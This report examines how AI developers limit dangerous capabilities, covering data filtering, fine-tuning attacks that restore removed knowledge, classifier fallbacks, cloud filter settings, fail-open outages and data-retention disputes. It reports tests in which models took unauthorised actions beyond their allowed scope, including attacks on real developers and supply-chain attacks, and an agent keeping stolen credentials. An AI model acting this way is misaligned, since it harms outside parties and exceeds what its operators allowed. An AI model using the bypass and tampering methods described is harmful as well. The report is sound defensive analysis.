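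In absolute terms, this is not much protection. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but argue that good training data would be harder to get than compute, and note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000. That sum also paid for writing the test questions, so it probably overstates what an attacker would have to spend collecting documents.

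Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored the company's pretraining data with a classifier made in the same way as those that guard Claude, and trained pairs of models with and without the flagged documents. Accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured from the 25% that guessing would give, the loss is

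1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a much more capable model. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

They found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. A large model given only written instructions did best on their test documents, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small trained classifier. Yet when they used the large model as a second check on the small classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones in the test.

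Both projects filtered whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing only the relevant tokens within a document gave a better trade-off, and that this advantage grew with model size.

### Whether missing knowledge is hard to relearn

It seems natural that a model which never saw some information should be slow to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that this doesn't follow. Take a model that computes a × x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. If a = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The error is

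½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and the model is always right. It had no information about the answer, yet it was as easy to teach as a model can be.

Real models aren't this simple, so the team also tested two that O'Brien and colleagues had released. The team first made a change to the filtered model that took little compute and didn't alter its behaviour. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, this model reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the change, it reached 58.5%.

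At one point, Rosati and colleagues go further than their results support, concluding that the original resistance was only an artefact of how the model's weights were arranged. On questions outside the fine-tuning data, the prepared model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some of the gap may remain, although the error bars overlap. Elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. Still, a developer shouldn't promise that a filtered model will withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning when a slightly different attack may need far fewer.

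Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether removal lasts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more compute. Developers usually release such specialised biology models with open weights, so anyone can fine-tune them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder. While pretraining on filtered text, they regularly added steps that trained the model to predict medical text badly. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's performance as with filtering alone. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and it would be worth repeating Rosati and colleagues' test on these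 models.

### Confining a topic to weights that the developer deletes

Filtering depends on good labels, which are hard to get for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of only 44% when it caught 98% of hazardous documents, which means that about 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The model also learns from any hazardous documents that the classifier misses.

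Their own method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few weights in every layer of the model and treats the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as dangerous passes through the whole network, but the software discards the resulting changes to all weights outside the reserved ones.
- Text labelled as safe passes through with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
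- Text with no clear label trains everything as usual.

The team expected unlabelled dangerous text to change mostly the reserved weights, because those already handle the topic, and found that it did. In one experiment, a model with 64 million parameters learned English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous topic. The team left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. Filtering would have missed these tokens, and the model would have learned from all of them. After the team deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled total.

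They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, removed its biology knowledge in several ways, and measured how much biology text it needed to catch up with an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
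| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so relearning it took about two thirds as much biology text as the original collection contained. That is close to learning the subject from scratch. The method also made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient. But these models are tiny by commercial standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, since models this small can't do anything dangerous.

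Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. They added one small module per topic to each layer of the network. The layer's output is

output = core(x) + Σ m_i × module_i(x)

where m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Their main model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

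When the team labelled only half the training data, switching a module off left the model about as good at predicting text on that topic as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. Filtering the data instead left the model at 85%, because all the unlabelled text stayed in. Both methods left much of the ability in place, though some of it is just knowledge of English, which helps with any text. Encouragingly, in tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap with an ordinary model on removed topics grew with size, while performance on other topics held up.

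The evidence on tampering is more limited. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues did. That was enough to reverse most of MaxEnt's effect, but it's a weak test of the modules. They also don't know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

### Giving the knowledge back in the prompt

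A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when a user or a search tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with it, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods withstood fine-tuning and supplied text when both were used together.

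O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have searched for it without the model. That is a good answer for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where the person may not know what to search for or how to combine the findings of twenty papers. A capable model could help with both. This weakness should become more serious as models get better at general reasoning, because a model that reasons well needs less stored knowledge to use a paper.

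The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could remove dual-use knowledge from the weights and connect the model to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

### Skills that can't be cut out

Filtering training data works best on facts that appear in few documents, such as how a particular virus mutates. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works much less well on general tendencies. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it.

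The ability to find software flaws is harder still to remove, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Programmers fixing bugs and attackers both look for what goes wrong when the input is unexpected. A model trained without any articles about hacking could still learn this from millions of bug reports and fixes. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible, whatever the method, when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one. They trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, which doesn't show that switching the module off made the model worse at finding flaws. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* has the same limit, because its classifier removes text related to a subject, which is not quite the same as the text that teaches a model to do something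 dangerous.

Some biological abilities may also emerge from general competence, in which case there may be no particular set of documents to remove from the training data. In an Anthropic test, models used general biological reasoning to predict how genetic changes affect a virus's outer shell. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained them for that task.

That helps explain why companies put classifiers around their most capable models. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical level for cybersecurity after the model, among other things, found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them to gain full control. OpenAI says safeguards must reliably stop malicious people from using this ability, which acknowledges that the model has it.

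### Experts who need the capability

Removing a capability also takes it away from people with good reasons to want it. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the organism that causes the disease, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A model that knew nothing about dangerous organisms or toxins would be little help with either project.

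A company can turn off a classifier for a vetted laboratory. If it left the dangerous material out of the training data instead, it could fine-tune a separate copy on that material, but Shilov and colleagues mention evidence that this may work less well than including it in pretraining. Localised removal handles this better, since the developer can keep the full version for trusted users and give everyone else a version without the reserved weights. But if a hosted service switches those weights on only for vetted users, they are still on the company's servers, and a thief who copied the whole model would get them too.

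### Models tested with their classifiers off

Roland and colleagues object that classifiers restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying capability intact. Classifiers are designed to work this way, so tests of a protected model measure the model and its filters together. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A model that was bad at hacking could have produced the same result, but Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at hacking.

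To find out what the main model can do, evaluators have to switch the filters off. AISI did this in July 2026, when it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated company networks, with access to the real internet. The agents had to break into the simulated networks and find a hidden piece of data. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, some aimed at real software developers, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks in scope and listed several systems that weren't.

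In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches organisations by compromising software they rely on.

The July results are not estimates of what the public could get from the models AISI tested. AISI said that its conditions don't reflect how companies offer their models, as CyberScoop reports, and that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The tests also don't separate what a model can do from what it does without being asked, so a model that never attacked an outside system in these simulations might still be able to.

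Tests with the filters on can hide a difference like the one between Astra and the earlier OpenAI models. If a classifier blocked every such attempt, all the models would have a rate of zero, and the developer could truthfully report that the safeguards worked equally well for each. If the capability had been successfully removed, a test with the classifiers off should show it, because the model would still do badly.

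### Fallback to a less capable model

Fallback mixes blocking and removal. When the classifier blocks a request, a model with less of the dangerous ability answers instead. Fable 5's weights are unchanged, so the protection still depends on the classifier detecting the request.

Suppose a harmful request gets help worth s from the strong model and w from the weaker one, and the classifier misses a share m of such requests. The expected help is

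m × s + (1 − m) × w

It looks as though a refusal would be safer, since the weaker model's contribution would disappear. But anyone refused by Fable 5 can take the same question to an older model that the company also offers to the public, and get w there. Compared with a world in which only the older model exists, releasing the strong one with a fallback adds

m × s + (1 − m) × w − w = m × (s − w)

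With invented values of s = 1, w = 0.3 and m = 0.05, that is 0.035. So a fallback barely reduces safety if the weaker model is already public with the same safeguards, and it gives users whose requests were wrongly blocked a decent answer.

A fallback achieves little if the weaker model is nearly as good at the dangerous task, because s − w is then close to zero. The June patch, for example, sent requests to a model that could find the same flaws. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less useful than Fable 5 to a malicious biologist, but a developer has to check this for each blocked subject, because a replacement can be much weaker at virology and nearly equal at programming.

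The replacement also improves over time, as it did when Anthropic switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Each change gives wrongly blocked users better answers but may also raise w for attackers, so the company has to test each new model on the restricted subjects with the replacement's own filters off. A version of the main model with only the dangerous module switched off might make a better replacement than an older model, since it would lose little ability on other subjects. No published test of such a fallback seems to exist.

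### Comparing the options

| | Open release | Resistance to tampering | Reversibility | Cost to dual-use work | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with refusal | Users can leave it out | None for anyone with the weights | Easy to lift or retrain | Experts get no answer unless vetted | One wrong block or harmful answer at a time |
| Classifier with fallback | Users can leave it out | None for anyone with the weights | Easy to lift or retrain | Experts get a weaker answer unless vetted | A wrong block costs less |
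| Filtering pretraining data | Stays in effect | Strongest in early tests, but disputed | Needs more training, perhaps a new model | Everyone loses the knowledge | Lasts until the developer retrains |
| Unlearning | Stays in effect at first | Weak, and ordinary fine-tuning can undo it | Easy if the developer keeps the original | Everyone using that version loses the knowledge | The developer can start again from the original |
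| Localised removal | Works if the developer deletes the weights first | Similar to filtering in small models | Easy if the developer keeps the deleted weights | Vetted users can have the full version | Missed labels matter less than in filtering |

The last column is a strong reason to prefer classifiers where the boundary is uncertain. Filtering uses a classifier too, but applies it once to the training text instead of to every request. If the filter wrongly drops a thousand papers on vaccines, every user has a slightly worse model until the next pretraining run. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked far too much at first, but the company could correct most of that in two months because the knowledge was still in Fable 5.

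Removal makes most sense for specialised facts that few people need and that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the details of producing a nerve agent. It is the only one of these safeguards that can stay in place when a model's weights are released, and on a hosted model it limits what an attacker gets after beating the classifier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering and refusal training can reinforce each other, and warns against relying on filtering alone. Developers can't yet separate the dangerous skill from the useful one in hacking and much of advanced biology, so they will probably leave the capability in hosted models and rely on controlling who can use it.

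## Who sets the filters: developers, deployers and cloud providers

Many organisations rent a model through a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon, which sells computing and access to other companies' models. The provider often adds its own filters and lets customers adjust them. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they are present wherever the model runs, but the protection a separate filter gives depends on who controls its settings.

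Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for writing medical notes. Four parties affect what the assistant will do:

- The developer trains the main model and may run classifiers on every request.
- The cloud provider hosts the model and offers further filters.
- The deployer, here the hospital, builds the product and chooses whatever settings it is allowed to choose.
- The user, here a nurse, usually has no settings and may not know which filters are on.

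One company can have more than one of these roles. Google develops Gemini and sells it through its own cloud, and Anthropic sells Claude directly as well as through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### What deployers can change

Microsoft's Azure filters check text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and grade each as safe, low, medium or high severity. By default, they block medium and high severity in both requests and answers, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Any customer can set them to block low severity as well, or to block only high severity, and can also switch off a separate check for jailbreaks, which is on by default.

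A customer needs Microsoft's approval to switch off the four main filters or set them to "annotate only", which labels the text but blocks nothing. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft says in the instructions for its older portal that nobody can currently become one. If that still holds, most new customers can loosen these filters but can't remove them. However, Microsoft also says filtering isn't available for some models offered through another of its hosting options.

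Amazon leaves more to the deployer. A guardrail, Amazon's name for a set of filters, checks a request when the deployer's software names that guardrail in the call, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The content filters cover six categories, and the deployer sets their strength to none, low, medium or high, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The deployer can also mark which part of a request to check and leave out search results or the earlier conversation. This may prevent some false positives, but the guardrail will miss anything harmful in the unmarked part.

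In a third arrangement, described in Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters for Gemini are off by default because of what Google calls the model's "inherent safety", so Google relies mostly on safety training for the subjects those filters cover. Other protections are always on. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples, while Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. The two lists overlap only on child abuse, so a deployer should check the rules for the service it uses.

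| Service | Starting position | What a deployer can change | What it can't change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, main filters | Blocks medium and high severity | Block low severity too, or only high | Blocking of high severity |
| Bedrock Guardrails | No guardrail unless the call names one | Strength of each filter, or log-only | Safeguards run by the model's developer |
| Gemini API | Adjustable filters off | Turn filters on and set thresholds | Protection against core harms, such as child abuse |

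The developer's own classifiers can apply regardless of what the deployer chooses. Anthropic's policies for its most capable models apply on every cloud platform that offers those models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and its real-time classifiers check all traffic. If a bank used Fable 5 through Amazon without Guardrails, Anthropic's classifiers could therefore still block a request about nerve agents. The bank would have to join one of Anthropic's trusted access programmes to have those classifiers relaxed.

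A deployer can always add a filter, such as an open model that applies the deployer's own written policy. The added filter can make the product stricter than the developer intended, but it can't loosen a fixed filter.

### One request under three settings

Suppose a volunteer on a crisis line asks the assistant to summarise a caller's message about self-harm for the next shift. The service runs on Azure, whose classifier rates the request as low severity for self-harm and the summary, which describes the injuries, as medium. (These ratings are invented.) The main model is the same in each row of the table and would write the summary.

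| Setting | Request, low severity | Answer, medium severity | What the volunteer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: block low and above | Blocked | Never written | An error message |
| Default: block medium and above | Allowed | Blocked | No summary, or only the start of one if the answer was streaming |
| Log-only | Allowed and labelled | Allowed and labelled | The whole summary |

With the log-only setting, the crisis line's software receives a label marking the answer as containing medium-severity self-harm content. The label has no effect unless somebody has written code to act on it or reads the records later. The main model still has its safety training, so it might well refuse a request for instructions on self-harm under all three settings.

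The crisis line could get the same summary without Microsoft's approval by setting the filter to block only high-severity content. But without approval, the filter would probably still block a fairly small number of callers' messages, and those may be the urgent ones that the next shift most needs to know about.

Log-only settings are useful for testing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends detect mode, the AWS log-only setting, for comparing filter strengths and finding false positives before customers notice them. The drawback is that a filter left in this mode, like a web firewall left in logging mode, records harmful content but doesn't block it.

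### Filters loosened by mistake

A deployer can weaken a filter by accident, partly because the settings are easy to misread. Azure's main filters rate how severe content is, and a threshold of "high" blocks the least because only the most severe content reaches it. Bedrock's filters rate how confident the classifier is that content is harmful, and a strength of "high" blocks the most, including text rated harmful with only low confidence.

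Microsoft's documentation is wrong in two places about which severity thresholds are stricter. Its overview of guardrails says the high setting flags only the most severe content, but labels that setting "most restrictive". Its configuration instructions advise customers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds and to adjust downward later. A customer who followed that advice would start with the most lenient setting available without approval.

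Deployers can also lose protections they expected to have, because one guardrail can override another. Suppose the hospital's security team puts a strict guardrail on the main model, and a programmer on one ward builds an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks with other software. If the programmer gives the agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the model's. In an example from Microsoft, the agent's guardrail has no control for violence in tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software, so Azure doesn't check those calls for violence. A programmer can also name a different guardrail for a single request, which overrides the usual one.

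Microsoft doesn't allow anyone to edit its default guardrail, but a customer can create another one and assign it instead, with immediate effect. Customers need approval to delete the four main controls, although any customer can override them with a looser threshold.

Checks slow a system down, which gives deployers a reason to leave some out. Microsoft estimates that each guardrail check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check on each call and each result, would run 40 checks and take two to four seconds longer. That delay is tolerable in a long research task but annoying in a conversation.

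A filter can also simply stop working. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the system is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message that the deployer's software can look for. Suppose this happens to one request in a thousand, independently each time. Someone who sent the same harmful request 1,000 times would have a

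1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

chance of getting at least one through unchecked. Real outages come in clusters, so the calculation is only a rough guide. For a medical notes service, delivering an unfiltered answer may well be better than failing in the middle of a shift. It would be a bad choice for a classifier that guards against help with biological weapons, where one answer can matter a great deal.

### The case for deployer control

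Deployers need different limits, and the developer can't easily know what each one needs. A hospital has to record injuries and drug overdoses, and a crisis line has to discuss suicide with people who are considering it. Google gives the milder example of a video game whose characters talk about dangerous things. A single threshold would either make the hospital's assistant useless or be too permissive for a children's homework app.

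Deployers also know who their users are. An answer on Microsoft's support forum advises a medical organisation to apply for modified filters because the standard ones were blocking phrases that clinicians needed. It suggests submitting a risk assessment, limits on which clinicians have access, full records of how transcripts are handled, and examples of the blocked phrases. This evidence is sensible because it covers how the organisation will replace the protection it wants to remove, but it is a lot of paperwork for a small clinic.

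The argument works less well for a security firm. Azure's four main categories don't include hacking, so changing their settings does little for someone who needs help writing an exploit. Gemini's protection against cyberattacks is fixed, and on Fable 5 the model's developer decides. The companies have mostly kept control of the settings for the most dangerous uses.

The main objection to deployer control also applies to companies that host open models: an attacker can choose the least careful one. Suppose 1,000 companies offer products on the same model. In 990 of them, the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and in the other ten it is set to log-only. Averaged over all 1,000 products, the filters miss

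0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 6%

which looks almost as good as 5%. But an attacker who finds one of the ten faces no filter at all.

How much this matters depends on who can reach the products with loosened filters. An outsider has little opportunity to misuse a hospital assistant that only 500 logged-in staff can use, unless somebody steals a password, but anyone can use a public chatbot with the same settings. Microsoft can consider such differences when it decides whether to approve a customer's request, which isn't possible when any customer can change the threshold without approval.

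Who would be harmed also matters. If a game's dialogue is too violent, the company's own players are harmed and complain, so the company has good reason to correct it. If a careless deployer's chatbot helps somebody make a nerve agent, the victims are strangers who had no say in the settings. Deployers can therefore reasonably be given most of the control over violence and sexual content, within legal limits, but no control over the filters for catastrophic harms. Google's division between adjustable and fixed protections roughly follows this principle, as does Anthropic's insistence on running its own classifiers on every platform.

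### Who keeps the records

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so a developer needs stored conversations to detect it. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer analyses each request and then discards it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it ended that arrangement for its most capable models and required at least 30 days of storage. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the rule didn't apply to Anthropic's latest Opus model.

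Anthropic's reasons are fairly strong. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes misuse spread over several accounts and cases involving credentials stolen from business customers. Each request made with stolen credentials can look ordinary, so the theft shows up only as a change in behaviour over time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

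But the reasons for storing data don't establish how long to keep it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never claimed detection needs exactly 30 days.

Customers objected mainly to Anthropic holding and reading the records. Banks, hospitals and law firms have rules about who may see confidential material, and giving Anthropic access could mean notifying their own clients and rewriting contracts. Under its general policy, Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and approved reviewers could read it through a logged process, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result.

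Buying Claude through a cloud provider didn't necessarily avoid the problem. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that even when Microsoft hosted Claude on Azure, Anthropic processed the data independently and could review flagged content. One practitioner it quotes said that a large, unnamed Dutch bank had forbidden the arrangement for this reason, but this is a single second-hand account. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report in which Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and a real risk to the business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

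On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for looking for patterns across requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it said it had designed with more than 100 customers.

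### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards divides the work

Under the new system, the customer keeps the records and automated software searches them. In outline:

1. The customer's requests and Claude's answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. Software scans the stored records from time to time for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.
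3. If it finds something, the customer receives an alert and decides how to respond.
4. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't open the conversations behind it.

Metz reports that the customer still has to keep the records for 30 days, so "zero data retention" now means only that the developer stores nothing. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for these models, told her that the scans would take 15 minutes and that the cloud service would run them using Anthropic's software. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves that provider's environment.

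Anthropic released a public beta on 23 November, which did not yet support Microsoft's platform. For everyone else, Anthropic still stores data for at least 30 days by default. As a temporary measure, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors for their own internal work with no retention, but Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw this. Its real-time classifiers still apply, so these customers lose only the protection of comparing requests over time.

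OpenAI's current rules are closer to Anthropic's than the dispute suggests, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Who holds the records | How long | What the developer gets when something is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for its most capable models | Anthropic | At least 30 days | The stored conversation |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | 30 days | An alert without the conversation |
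| OpenAI, default | OpenAI | Usually up to 30 days | Logs that may include the conversation |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Not given in its summary of the rules | The type of activity and its severity |

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and OpenAI can withdraw that option for a particular customer and model after written notice. It may then store the content in encrypted form without human review. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may also have people read the content that its classifiers flag. Images that may show child sexual abuse go to manual review under every arrangement. These exceptions are probably necessary, but customers should know about them before they build a confidential service on zero retention.

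When credentials are stolen, alerting the customer makes sense because the customer is the victim and can quickly check whether an employee made the requests. It makes less sense when the people who run the account are misusing it, since the alert may go straight to them. Anthropic's own alert then becomes the main protection. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company can use the limited signal it receives to decide on enforcement, and that customers can share the underlying content if they want to appeal. That puts some pressure on an honest customer to explain itself, but a false alarm could force a law firm to choose between losing access and revealing its client's secrets.

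The arrangement also makes it harder to fix the classifiers after a bypass. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic sees that something happened but not what the attacker wrote, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't use the data to train classifiers. Unless the customer chooses to share the exchange, the same bypass may keep working elsewhere. The customer also has to investigate the alerts, and a small company may not have the staff to do it.

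The privacy is also limited because software has to decrypt a conversation before searching it. A promise that no employee can read the records is therefore weaker than a promise that no system can. When both designs were new, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI has since produced a helpful technical paper on its system, but it is still the company's own description. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide requests from itself while the model processes them. Any classifier would then presumably have to run inside the same sealed system.

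### Who answers for a failure

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role, but it uses the word "deployer" differently from the AI industry. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model and sells it under its own name is normally the "provider" of that system, while the developer is the provider of the underlying model. So a company that the industry calls a deployer may have a provider's legal duties.

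Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce systemic risks, for example by using a classifier against biological weapons. For systems the Act treats as high-risk, including some medical software, the provider must manage the risks and the organisation using the system must follow the provider's instructions. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Switching off a filter might count as a substantial modification, but the Act has no specific rule about filter settings. The Act leaves compensation for victims mostly to other laws and to contracts.

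The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a voluntary framework in May 2026. Chuvala's *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* explains its main rule, that each activity has exactly one accountable party, and applies it to Anthropic's products. Neither Anthropic nor the coalition has endorsed his reading. He concludes that a company that builds on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface is accountable for filtering its application's output, but that Anthropic is accountable for the application if the company's staff use the ordinary Claude app instead. In his reading, Anthropic is always accountable for the model itself, including monitoring its output for abuse.

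The rule only works if people divide the activities finely enough, because each party can be accountable for a different part of the same failure. Suppose Azure's filter goes down and the crisis line's assistant gives a caller a harmful answer. Microsoft is responsible for keeping the filter running. The crisis line is responsible for checking for the error message and deciding whether to show an unfiltered answer, because Microsoft tells customers to do this. If the main model should have refused, its developer is also partly responsible.

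Contracts that give a customer control over the settings often give it more responsibility too. A customer that gets zero retention from OpenAI must also make sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. This is fair if the customer keeps its own records and has people to read them, but a customer that wanted zero retention so that no records would exist lacks the means to do this.
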